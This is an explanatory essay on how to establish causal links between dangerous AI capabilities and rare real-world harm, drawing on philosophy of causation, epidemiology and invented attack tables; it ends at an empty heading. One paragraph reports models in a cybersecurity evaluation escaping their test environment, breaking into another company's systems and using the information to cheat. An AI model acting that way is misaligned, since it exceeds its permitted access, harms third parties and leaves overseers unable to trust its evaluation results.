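# Establishing causal links between dangerous AI capabilities and real-world harm that occurs only sometimes

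## Why a dangerous capability usually produces no harm

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do, or help a person do, that could contribute to serious harm. Examples include finding an unknown flaw in a hospital's software, helping a novice troubleshoot a virology experiment, and keeping up an intimate conversation for weeks with someone who is thinking about suicide. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Nearly all of that use ends without anyone getting hurt.

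When someone does get hurt, people disagree about the model's role. A mother suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits accusing the company of negligence resulting in a 15-year-old's death and in mental health harms. Another plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI responds that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plans and was not obliged to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Neither that response nor the fact that millions of other users shot nobody establishes whether the shooting would have happened without the chatbot.

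### Capability, hazard, risk and harm

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that AI writing often uses "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably. Safety engineers distinguish the two. A hazard is anything that can cause harm under some conditions, however unlikely. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Both definitions follow ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis of many product-safety standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) apply the guide to AI. Harm is the actual injury, death or loss. For example, bleach under the sink is a hazard in any house. The risk is higher if a toddler lives there, but even then the bleach usually causes no harm.

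A dangerous capability is a hazard in this sense, and testing a model can show that the hazard exists. This is difficult because the result can change completely with the test conditions. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of one common class of memory flaws. When another project gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. A passed test therefore sets a lower bound on what the model can do. It remains uncertain how the model will perform against real targets, which are not drawn from the test set, and whether anyone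 will try to use it against them.

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the think tank CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. To cause harm, an actor needs things such as expertise, money, materials, access and personnel. A model can provide some of these, but in most domains it does not provide all of them, and lacking the rest can keep the actor from causing harm.

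### What else must be present

Harm requires either a person who intends it or a user vulnerable enough to be harmed by an ordinary conversation. If a thousand students and one poisoner receive the same instructions, only the poisoner might use them to harm someone.

The person also needs access to a model that will help. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they block accounts they link to known attackers. These barriers don't stop everyone. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can download an open-weight model, one whose files are public, and run it offline, where no company can see what they do.

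Causing harm also takes resources that a model cannot supply. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot provide centrifuges, and it can write propaganda for someone who has no audience. This is why CSIS treats the same model as a very different risk in the hands of a novice, a trained expert and a state programme. The expert and the state already have most of what they need and may lack only one thing. Bengio and colleagues report an unresolved dispute over whether harmful capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or mainly enable novices.

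Defences also have to fail before a dangerous capability causes harm. A company that sells synthetic DNA may screen an attacker's order and decline it. A hospital may already have patched the software flaw that an attacker planned to exploit.

Whether an attempt succeeds also depends partly on luck. In some fields, even experts with money and equipment fail at most of what they try. CSIS recounts a 2026 study in which researchers used AI models to design viruses that infect bacteria, then synthesised and tested nearly 300 of the designs and found that 16 worked.

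Harm does not always require an ill-intentioned person. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. For harms in which an AI system slips out of human control, Bengio and colleagues name three conditions: the capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. The model's propensity replaces human motive as a condition, and the other conditions are largely unchanged.

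Harm occurs only when all its necessary conditions coincide, so it cannot be more common than the rarest of them. This explains most of the absence of harm so far. That absence is limited reassurance, however, because the rarest condition may have nothing to do with the model. If would-be attackers fail today because they lack an expensive material, and that material becomes cheap, the number of harms can rise sharply without any change in the model.

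### Smoking, and two kinds of causal claim

Most causes are not always followed by their effects. Smoking causes lung cancer, for example, but some smokers never get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) lists this as the first of several problems with the philosopher David Hume's definition, under which a cause is always followed by its effect. The entry gives two possible reasons why an effect may not appear. Circumstances may differ from case to case (one smoker has a genetic susceptibility and another does not), or the world may be partly a matter of chance, so that no prior event fully guarantees what comes next.

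Hardly anyone now disputes that smoking causes lung cancer, yet most smokers do not develop it by age 75. *The cumulative risk of lung cancer among current, ex- and never-smokers* (Crispo, Brennan and colleagues, 2004) combined a study of 6,523 men with lung cancer and 9,468 without it with national cancer rates. It estimated that about one in seven men who kept smoking in Britain, Germany or Italy would develop the disease by that age, leaving aside deaths from other causes. In Sweden the figure was 6.6 percent, about half as much, and the paper could not fully explain the difference. Among men who had never smoked, the risk was between 0.2 and 0.6 percent. *Relationship of tobacco smoking to cause-specific mortality* (Joshy, Soga and colleagues, 2025) followed 178,169 Australians and found that the lung cancer death rate was about 18 times as high in current smokers as in people who had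 never smoked. Smoking can cause lung cancer even though most smokers avoid it because a cause can raise the probability of its effect without making it certain, an idea on which philosophers have built whole theories.

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim of general causation, that one kind of thing causes another. It can be true even if many smokers never get lung cancer. "Jill's heavy smoking caused her lung cancer", adapted from the encyclopedia's example, is a claim of actual causation, that one particular event caused another. This claim is false if Jill never smoked or never got lung cancer. It may be false even if she did both, since people who never smoked also get lung cancer.

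People arguing about AI shift between general and actual causal claims. "Access to this model increases the number of successful cyberattacks" is a general claim, and a developer deciding on a release needs to know whether it is true. "ChatGPT caused this death" is an actual claim, which a grieving family has to establish. Proving a general claim does not establish what caused a particular death, and a court's finding about one death does not show how often such deaths occur.

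### The baseline and uplift

Saying that a model makes harm more likely means comparing what happens with the model to what would happen without it. People tend to leave out the second situation, the baseline, in which all other tools are still available, including search engines, textbooks, accomplices and, by now, other AI models.

Researchers use different baselines to judge how much risk a model adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses attackers who make little or no use of AI. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk a model adds compared with "existing models or other technologies". A model released a month after an equally capable rival may look alarming against the first baseline but add almost no risk against the second. However, comparing each model only with existing ones can miss a large increase in risk that builds up over a long series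 of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last.

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the AI model than at the baseline. Organisations use the term differently, so readers need to check what a reported "uplift of 40 percent" measures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, that the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and that OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means a difference between two versions of a model.

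*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three forms of uplift: a higher chance of success per attack, more attacks, and attacks on bigger or better-defended victims.

### An invented example

In this invented example, 10,000 people attempt the same harmful act in one year. With the AI model, 14 of them succeed. Ten would have succeeded without it, given the same people, defences and other available tools.

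| | Attempts | Successes | Failures | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 0.10% |
| With the model | 10,000 | 14 | 9,986 | 0.14% |

Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, summarise such a table in several ways. They call contact with the suspected cause "exposure", which here means access to the model.

The risk ratio is the probability of harm with exposure divided by the probability without it:

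0.0014 ÷ 0.0010 = 1.4

The risk difference is the probability of harm with exposure minus the probability without it:

0.0014 − 0.0010 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000

The excess fraction is the share of harms among the exposed that exceeds the number expected without exposure:

(14 − 10) ÷ 14 = 4 ÷ 14, or about 29 percent

With the model, 99.86 percent of the year's attempts still fail, compared with 99.90 percent without it. The failure rates are so close that someone who looks only at them may conclude that the model does nothing, yet successful attacks rise by 40 percent. Both comparisons are correct, but either can mislead on its own. In absolute terms, the model adds one success for every 2,500 attempts. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad a success is, which the table doesn't show. Four extra shopliftings and four extra releases of a pathogen would give the same figures but very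 different risks.

The invented example involves a weaker effect than smoking, as well as a rarer outcome. Crispo and colleagues' lung cancer risks for German men, 14.3 percent for continuing smokers and 0.6 percent for men who never smoked, give a risk ratio of about 24 and an excess fraction of about 96 percent. Nearly all the lung cancers among those smokers would not otherwise have occurred, whereas 10 of the 14 successes in the invented example would have been expected anyway.

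The model may have contributed to more than four of the 14 successes, so it would be a mistake to give each one a 29 percent chance of having been caused by the model. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls a close relative of this mistake a common fallacy. The excess fraction counts only harms that would not have happened at all without the model. Suppose an attacker succeeded by following the model's instructions but would otherwise have succeeded a month later using a library book. The model contributed to that attack but added nothing to the year's total. In the terms of *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, a paper on the same problem in disease, this is an "etiologic" case but not an "excess" one. The counts cannot show how many successes the model contributed to, or which ones.

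The example also holds the number of attempts at 10,000. A real model might lead more people to try, or let them aim at larger targets. A ratio of success rates does not include the harm that either change would add.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for a well-scoped causal claim, which must name the population, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the comparison and the period. One such claim would be that, among 10,000 people attempting this act in one year, access to the model caused four more successes than the same people would have had using only the other available tools.

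That sentence raises three questions. The first is what "caused" means when 9,986 attempts produced no harm. The second is what evidence could support the claim. No one can observe the year without the model, so someone has to estimate the 10 from controlled trials or from records of real attacks, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a rise in recorded cyberattacks may reflect AI assistance or merely better detection. The third is how much of that evidence a decision needs. A court is judging one harm that has already happened and can wait for testimony, but a developer about to release a model may have to decide before any of the 14 has happened.

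## Defining a cause that often fails to produce its effect

David Hume wrote in 1748 that we may define a cause as "an object, followed by another", where every object like the first is followed by one like the second (reproduced by IntraText). This is the classic statement of a regularity theory, which holds that causation is just one kind of event always following another. The theory implies that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that access to an AI model does not cause successful attacks, since 9,986 of the 10,000 attackers in the invented example failed even with access.

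Weakening "always" to "usually" does not help, since 14 successes in 10,000 is far from usual. The theory also counts some things as causes that are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of salt that a sorcerer has hexed. The salt dissolves every time someone puts it in water, but the hex has nothing to do with it. Hume added, as a restatement, that without the first object the second would never have existed. The hex meets his original definition of a cause but not this one, because the salt would have dissolved anyway. Philosophers have built a separate family of theories on this second definition.

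### Missing partner conditions

A cause may produce its effect only sometimes because it needs other factors to be present. Hume held in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (Standard Ebooks edition) that an object which exists for some time without producing its effect "is not its sole cause" and needs help from something else.

In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher Mackie (1965) gives the example of a house fire that investigators conclude was caused by a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was also not sufficient, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right spot. But the short-circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two would not have been sufficient without the short-circuit.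 Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result.

In symbols, A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and Y,

(A and X) or Y

is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. For an AI-assisted attack, A is the model's help and X is everything else the attack needs, such as intent, materials and a weak defence. Y covers every complete route that does without the model, for instance an expert accomplice with the same materials and the same target. Most access to the model ends without harm because X is usually missing. Some attacks succeed without the model because of Y.

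Which contributing factor looks like "the" cause depends on the cases being compared, which Mackie calls the causal field. A virus may explain what causes influenza in people generally, but not why only some people fall ill when the virus is present. Likewise, intent distinguishes attackers from all the other users of a model, but the difference between successful attackers and failed ones who used the same model may be a hospital's unpatched software. A police officer can cite intent and a security engineer can cite the unpatched software without disagreeing.

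Epidemiologists use a similar model. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) call a complete set of conditions a sufficient cause and each condition in it a component cause. They draw each set as a pie with the components as slices. Flipping a light switch is a component cause because it turns on the light only if the power, wiring and bulb are also working. People think of the switch as the cause because it is usually the last condition to be met.

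The strength of a component cause depends on how common the other components are. In the invented example, the model adds four successes per 10,000 attempts. If it caused no attempt to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, then four people had everything they needed except what the model provided. If a screening programme lapses and that number rises to 40, the same model produces a risk difference of 40 in 10,000. An uplift figure based on this year's attackers and defences may therefore be badly out of date next year.

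The shares of cases attributed to different causes can also add up to more than 100 percent. Rothman and Greenland use hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink, and 12 for those who do both. Without smoking, the people who do both would have a rate of 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75 percent. Without alcohol, they would have a rate of 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67 percent. The total exceeds 100 percent because some cases need both causes and count toward both shares.

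The shares of harm due to different causes can add up to more than 100 percent. When government scientists proposed in the 1970s that up to 40 percent of cancer came from exposures at work, critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most of the total. Rothman and Greenland call that reply fallacious, and the same argument about AI would be too. If poor screening of DNA orders accounts for 80 percent of some kind of attack, AI models may still account for more than 20 percent, because one attack may need both.

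### Chance

Mackie's account requires that some complete set of conditions guarantees the result. He calls this "an assumption that we commonly make", and it may be false. If the world is partly random, two attackers could be alike in every respect and one could succeed while the other fails, with no missing condition to explain the difference.

Philosophers have disagreed about whether science must assume that every event has a sufficient cause. Hesslow (1981), in *Causality and Determinism*, argued that it must, partly because scientists reason by elimination. If a man with a universally fatal disease takes a new medicine and recovers, we credit the medicine because nothing else could have saved him. Suppes (1984), in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, replied that almost no disease is universally fatal. Some patients recover untreated, so crediting the medicine is ordinarily a judgement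 of probability, which doesn't require every recovery to have a sufficient cause.

The dispute over determinism may not matter much for AI misuse. An attack might fail because an administrator happened to install a patch that morning. Even if the patch was inevitable, nobody estimating the risk could have known about it. Weinberger points out in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* that a causal model can contain probabilities even if the world is deterministic. A probabilistic definition of cause therefore works on either view.

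### Raising the probability of harm

Write P(E given C) for the probability that an effect E happens, given that C happens. The simplest probabilistic definition is that C is a cause of E if and only if

P(E given C) > P(E given not-C).

In the invented example, the probability of success is 0.0014 with access to the model and 0.0010 without it, so access is a cause of success. The hex is not a cause of the salt dissolving, because salt is just as likely to dissolve without it.

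Suppes calls an earlier event that raises the probability of a later one a prima facie cause, meaning a cause at first sight. He illustrates this with records of 818 people from a 1915 study of cholera inoculation. Of the 279 people who were inoculated, 276 (98.9 percent) escaped the disease, compared with 473 (87.8 percent) of the 539 who were not.

Whenever C raises the probability of E, E also raises the probability of C. If the two rows of the invented example are two groups of 10,000 similar people, 14 of the 24 who succeeded had the model (58 percent), compared with 9,986 of the 19,976 who failed (just under 50 percent). Success therefore raises the probability of having had access, so the simple definition implies that successful attacks cause people to have had access to AI. Suppes rules this out by requiring the cause to come before the effect.

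Even if one thing comes before another, something else may have caused both. Storms are more likely after a barometer falls, but the falling barometer does not cause them. A drop in air pressure causes both. Air pressure here is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect, and so can create or hide an association between them. Money could easily be a confounder in records of cyberattacks. A well-funded group can pay for both the best AI model and experienced staff, and its high success rate might be due entirely to the staff.

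### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in a book published in 1956 after his death, proposed a test for such cases. A factor B screens off C from E if

P(E given C and B) = P(E given B).

In words, once we know B, learning C tells us nothing more about E. Once we know that the air pressure has dropped, the barometer is no further help in predicting the storm. Reichenbach's definition, which Suppes reached independently in 1970, has three conditions. C is a cause of E if and only if:

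1. C happens before E.
2. C raises the probability of E.
3. No event earlier than C, or simultaneous with it, screens off C from E.

The last condition has a time limit because intermediate links in a causal chain also screen off causes from their effects. Suppose a model helps someone write a working exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and the exploit lets them into a hospital's network. If the exploit is the model's only contribution, then once we know that the attacker has it, knowing whether a model helped write it doesn't change the probability of a break-in. The exploit screens off the model from the break-in, even though the model played a part. Reichenbach's definition excludes the exploit because it comes after the model's help.

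### When the totals point the wrong way

A confounder can also hide a real effect, or turn it upside down. Here is an invented set of 2,000 attacks, in which some attackers use AI and others do not:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 12 of 100 succeed (12%) | 90 of 900 succeed (10%) |
| Unskilled attackers | 18 of 900 succeed (2%) | 1 of 100 succeeds (1%) |
| All attackers | 30 of 1,000 succeed (3%) | 91 of 1,000 succeed (9.1%) |

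Attackers with AI do better than those without it in both groups, but about three times worse in the totals. An analyst who saw only the totals might conclude that AI protects hospitals.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses in each of its parts. Each total is an average of the two groups' success rates, but the weights differ:

With AI: (0.12 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.9) = 0.03

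Without AI: (0.10 × 0.9) + (0.01 × 0.1) = 0.091

Nine in ten AI users are unskilled, and nine in ten non-users are skilled, so the bottom row mostly compares beginners with professionals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a proof that such a reversal cannot happen unless the third factor, here skill, is correlated with the supposed cause. It also cites simulations in which tables of random numbers reverse at most 3 percent of the time. This low rate offers little reassurance, because attackers do not choose their tools at random. Professionals could plausibly ignore a chatbot that beginners depend on.

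The best-known real case comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted about 44 percent of the men who applied and about 35 percent of the women, according to Dong, Cai and Zhao. In most departments, though, women did about as well as men or slightly better. Women had applied more often than men to the departments that rejected most of their applicants.

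Simpson's paradox is a problem for Reichenbach's definition. In the table, AI lowers the overall probability of success, so it fails condition 2 and is not a cause of success. It may well even qualify as a cause of failure, because it comes first and raises the overall probability of failure from 90.9 to 97 percent. Skill does not screen it off, because that would require AI to make no difference within each group, and AI lowers the probability of failure in each. Suppes says that a reversal like this shows that a prima facie cause is spurious, but AI meets his own definition of "spurious" here only if some other earlier factor makes the difference vanish completely.

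### Holding the background fixed

Nancy Cartwright and Brian Skyrms saw the problem at about the same time. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, imagines a population in which smokers tend to exercise, and exercise prevents heart disease more effectively than smoking causes it. Smokers might then have less heart disease than other people. But among people who exercise, smoking makes heart disease more likely, and it does the same among people who don't. Her solution is to look only at groups that are alike in every other cause of the effect. C causes E if and only if

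P(E given C and B) > P(E given not-C and B)

for every background context B, where a context is one complete combination of the other causes of E, each either present or absent. The contexts leave out anything that C itself brings about. Nobody should hold fixed the tar in a smoker's lungs when asking whether smoking causes cancer, just as nobody should hold fixed the exploit that the model helped to write.

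If skill is the only other relevant factor in the table, there are two contexts, AI raises the probability of success in both, and Cartwright's definition gives the right answer. The definition can fail when there are more contexts. Striking a match does not raise the probability of a flame where there is no oxygen. So, as Weinberger notes, a strict requirement to raise the probability in every context implies that striking matches does not cause them to light. The same problem arises for nearly any dangerous capability. Some attackers have no materials, and some targets are not connected to any network. In those contexts the probability of harm is zero with or without the model, and one such context is enough to rule out the capability as a cause under the definition. Cartwright makes an exception for contexts in which the effect is certain anyway, but not for those in which it is impossible.

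She deals with interactions by making the causal claims more specific. Swallowing an acid or an alkali poison kills, but swallowing both may do no harm, so the true claim is that acid without alkali causes death. One could similarly say that AI help causes successful attacks among people who already have the materials and a reachable target. That claim is sensible, and much narrower than "this model causes attacks".

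Skyrms's weaker rule requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in at least one context and lower it in none. Under this rule, matches cause flames, and a model that helps some attackers without changing the others' chances of success counts as a cause of successful attacks. Economists call a version of this assumption monotonicity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simpson's Paradox*.

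Ellery Eells classified factors by how they change the probability of an effect across contexts. A positive cause raises it in every context, a negative cause lowers it in every context, and a neutral factor changes it in none. Any other factor is a mixed cause. Eells also held that a causal claim is always about some population, so the same factor can be a mixed cause among all attackers and a positive cause among beginners.

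### Dupré's rare gene

Contextual unanimity is the requirement that a cause raise the probability of its effect in every context. John Dupré attacked it in 1984 with an imaginary gene that makes the few people who carry it less likely to get lung cancer if they smoke. Smoking would then lower the probability of cancer in one context, so by the unanimity requirement it would not cause lung cancer. Skyrms's rule gives the same answer. If such a gene were discovered, hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. *Probabilistic Causality* (Dupré 1990) adds that we could probably never rule out that such people exist, so we would have no reason to believe that smoking causes cancer, and the tobacco industry's apologists would be vindicated.

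Dupré proposed averaging. C causes E if it raises the probability of E in a fair sample, one with the same mix of other causes as the whole population. To calculate this, take the success rate in each context, weight it by how common that context is in the population, and add up the results, once with C and once without. In the table, 1,000 of the 2,000 attackers are skilled and 1,000 are not, so each group has a weight of one half:

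With AI: (0.12 × 0.5) + (0.02 × 0.5) = 0.07

Without AI: (0.10 × 0.5) + (0.01 × 0.5) = 0.055

Using the same weights in both lines is enough to change the misleading totals of 3 and 9.1 percent to 7 and 5.5 percent, so AI is a cause of success. A controlled experiment equalizes the weights by assigning the model at random, so both groups should contain about the same share of skilled attackers. The raw totals would then come out near 7 and 5.5 percent without anyone having to measure skill.

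Eells (1987), in a reply also titled *Probabilistic Causality*, defended the unanimity requirement, and Weinberger quotes him dismissing the average effect as "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". An average can hide that a factor helps some people and harms others, and it changes whenever the mix of people changes. Eells would say that smoking is a mixed cause of lung cancer in a population that includes carriers of the rare gene, and a positive cause among people without the gene.

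Dupré answered that we would then not know whom our causal claims are about until we had found every relevant factor. Thirty-one yes-or-no factors produce more than two billion contexts, many of which would contain nobody. I think most people who have to make a decision will agree with him on this.

That objection is serious for anyone working with real data, and Cartwright's own paper has a formula much like Dupré's. She uses it to judge whether a strategy is effective for someone who does not know which context they are in. A developer deciding whether to release a model is in roughly that position.

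### A model that helps novices and misleads experts

The definitions conflict most clearly when a capability helps some attackers and hinders others. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 1 to 2 percent by explaining the basics, but lowers experts' success rate from 10 to 8 percent because they trust its confident mistakes. Suppose also that novices and experts are equally likely to use it, so that skill is not a confounder, and that no other factor matters.

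Whether a model raises or lowers the average success rate of attacks can depend on how many of the attackers are novices. If half are novices, for example, the average success rate is 5 percent with the model and 5.5 percent without it. If nine in ten are novices, it is 2.6 percent with the model and 1.9 percent without it. Because the direction of the effect changes with the mix of attackers, it is unclear from the averages alone whether the model should count as a cause of successful attacks.

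| Definition | Half are novices | Nine in ten are novices |
|---|---|---|
| Hume: success always follows | No | No |
| Mackie: part of some sufficient set of conditions | Yes, if such sets exist | Yes, if such sets exist |
| Reichenbach and Suppes: raises the overall probability, with no screening off | No, it causes failure | Yes |
| Cartwright: raises the probability in every context | No | No |
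| Skyrms: raises it somewhere, lowers it nowhere | No | No |
| Eells: positive, negative, neutral or mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Dupré: raises the weighted average | No, it prevents success | Yes |

Hume's definition is useless here, and Mackie's is too broad to guide a decision, since a model that gave one novice a missing piece while ruining a hundred expert attacks would still count as a cause. The model in our example is not a cause under Cartwright's or Skyrms's definition, but taking that as reassurance could do real damage. Releasing it would raise the number of successful attacks by more than a third in the population where nine in ten are novices.

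Dupré's average is the figure that a release decision needs, but it depends on who the attackers are as well as on the model. With these numbers, the model causes successful attacks if more than two-thirds of attackers are novices and prevents them if fewer are. Dupré finds this kind of result unsurprising. He says that if smoking harmed the hearts of people who don't exercise and protected the hearts of people who do, then whether it causes heart attacks would depend on how many people exercise. The result is still a problem for developers, because nobody knows what share of attackers are novices, and a model that is easy to use may attract more of them. The average also counts all successes equally, although an expert's success may do far more damage than a novice's.

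Eells's label "mixed" records that the model affects novices differently from other users, which the average hides. Knowing that the harm comes through novices, the developer could try to withhold the basic explanations from them, though the label doesn't settle whether to release the model.

The two philosophers may not disagree about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on probabilistic causation treats their dispute as one about how best to use the word "cause", since both agree that the factor makes a difference and on which groups it affects. Hitchcock's *Of Humean Bondage* (2003) argues more generally that philosophers should stop looking for "the" causal relation and describe the many ways events can depend on each other. People arguing about AI could similarly save some time by saying whether they mean an effect on everyone, on somebody or on average.

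### Why probability alone is not enough

Reichenbach and Suppes hoped to explain causation entirely in terms of probability and time, so that someone with no concept of a cause could identify causes from probabilities and the order of events. Few philosophers still think this is possible. Cartwright acknowledges that she gave up this aim in her own definition, which has the word "causes" on both sides. To find out whether C causes E, we have to compare groups that are alike in the other causes of E, so we have to know what those causes are.

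The definition has to mention other causes of the effect, because splitting a population by the wrong factor can be as misleading as not splitting it at all. Splitting the Berkeley figures by department was a good defence against the charge of discrimination because we already knew that applying to a crowded department gets people rejected. Cartwright asks what would have happened if the gap had vanished when someone split the applicants by how well they could roller-skate. Nobody would have accepted that as a defence, since skating ability has no bearing on admission, even though the arithmetic could be the same.

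The invented table of skilled and unskilled attackers can be made to tell a different story in the same way.

 

Suppose that all 2,000 attackers started out as beginners, that a coin toss decided who got the model, and that "skilled" describes what they had become a year later. Suppose also that most of those with the model relied on it and never became skilled. The counts in the table stay the same, but the bottom row now gives the model's total effect. Access to the model lowered the success rate from 9.1 to 3 percent by keeping people unskilled, and splitting the attackers by skill would hide this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the paradox gives the example of contraceptive pills, which can promote blood clots directly but also prevent them by preventing pregnancy, itself a cause of clots. Comparing only women with the same pregnancy status would therefore miss part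 of the pill's total effect.

Suppes's account can use dates to distinguish these two stories about skill, but dates are not enough to determine which of the countless earlier factors to hold fixed. Suppes doubted that anyone can know when two situations are alike in all their causes, and he saw no natural point at which to stop splitting the data. He also admitted that someone who looks at the results first can nearly always construct an artificial factor that makes a genuine cause look spurious. His remedy was to judge causes relative to a chosen set of concepts, but it is hard to see how to choose that set well without some causal knowledge.

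The encyclopedia's entry describes a consensus that every account of causation must use causal concepts, and names the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn as a dissenter. Weinberger thinks the question is less settled than people assume and that Spohn's theory deserves more study.

Weinberger's main complaint about the older theories is that they conflated two problems, confounding and effects that vary from person to person. In the table of 2,000 attacks, skill is a confounder because it influences both who uses AI and who succeeds, so ignoring it gives a wrong answer. In the case of the misled experts, skill changes the model's effect on a person but doesn't influence who uses the model, so ignoring skill gives a correct average, though not a very informative one. An investigator who wants the average effect therefore has to account for the confounders but can ignore many other causes, which makes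 Dupré's two billion contexts much less of a problem.

Researchers now mostly work with causal models, which are diagrams whose arrows represent assumptions about what influences what. From these diagrams they can calculate which factors to hold fixed. The assumptions need a basis, so researchers studying AI misuse have to find out who chooses to use a model, and why, before drawing conclusions from how often those people succeed.

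## Interventions, necessity and sufficiency

In the graph of a causal model, each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to one of its direct effects. For the invented table of 2,000 attacks, in which beginners were the main users of AI, the graph has three arrows:

- skill → AI use
- skill → success
- AI use → success

Leaving out an arrow is also a claim. This graph has no arrow from AI use to skill, so it rules out the possibility that relying on a model keeps people unskilled. If researchers suspect an unmeasured common cause, such as money, they can draw a double-headed arrow between the variables it influences.

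The Markov condition connects the arrows to probabilities. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing else in the graph except its effects helps us predict it. This applies Reichenbach's screening off to every variable. The condition can fail when the variables are too coarse. Suppose a researcher records skill only as "skilled" or "unskilled", and the best of the skilled attackers avoid chatbots. Skilled attackers who use chatbots would then do worse than skilled attackers who don't, even if chatbots made no difference to anyone.

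According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cartwright has argued that the condition need not hold where causes work by chance, and the philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward have defended it. Anyone who trusts a randomised trial relies on a special case of the condition. If a coin toss decides who gets the model, and those who get it succeed more often, we conclude that the model helped, because the coin toss could affect success only through the model.

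### Seeing and setting

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. He marks setting with "do", so P(success given do(AI)) is the probability of success if someone intervenes to give people the model. The intervention overrides whatever normally decides who uses AI, so every arrow that points into AI use is deleted from the graph.

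By the Markov condition, the probability of any combination in the table is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(skill) × P(AI use given skill) × P(success given AI use and skill)

If everyone gets the model, skill no longer affects who has it, and the middle factor drops out. Adding up what remains for skilled and unskilled attackers gives Dupré's weighted averages, 7 percent with AI and 5.5 percent without, and the graph now justifies weighting by skill. Comparing AI users with non-users without accounting for skill would give 3 percent with AI and 9.1 percent without.

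In the other story that fits the table, a coin toss decides who gets the model, and the arrow runs from AI use to skill. No arrow points into AI use, so intervening on it deletes nothing, and setting AI use gives the same answer as observing it. The two graphs therefore lead to opposite conclusions from identical counts. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) cites the general theorem behind this, which implies that data collected without intervening are not enough to establish what an intervention would do.

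### Woodward's conditions

Woodward's theory, interventionism, holds roughly that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Much depends on what counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* imagines an experimenter who sets a barometer's dial by hand, but looks at the air pressure first and sets the dial to match. Storms would still follow low readings, although the dial causes no storms. Woodward therefore requires four things of an intervention on X:

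1. It alone determines the value of X.
2. It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that brings it about affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. It leaves Y's other causes as they were, except those that lie between X and Y.

A study of AI access can easily break these rules. If a laboratory gives half its participants a model and coaches them in how to use it, the coaching may raise their success by teaching them things they would have needed even without the model. If staff give accounts to the participants who seem most motivated, the results may be due to motivation rather than the model.

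Critics call the theory circular because it explains causes by means of interventions and defines interventions by what they cause. Woodward accepts that he has not reduced causation to anything simpler. But we can check the four conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y, so we can learn that from an experiment. An intervention also need not be something people can do. Nobody can move the moon, but we can use Newton's theory to calculate how the tides would change, and Woodward counts that as enough. A claim about what attacks would have happened last year without a particular model can therefore make sense even though nobody can rerun the year, provided we have a sound basis for working out the answer.

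### What removing "the capability" means

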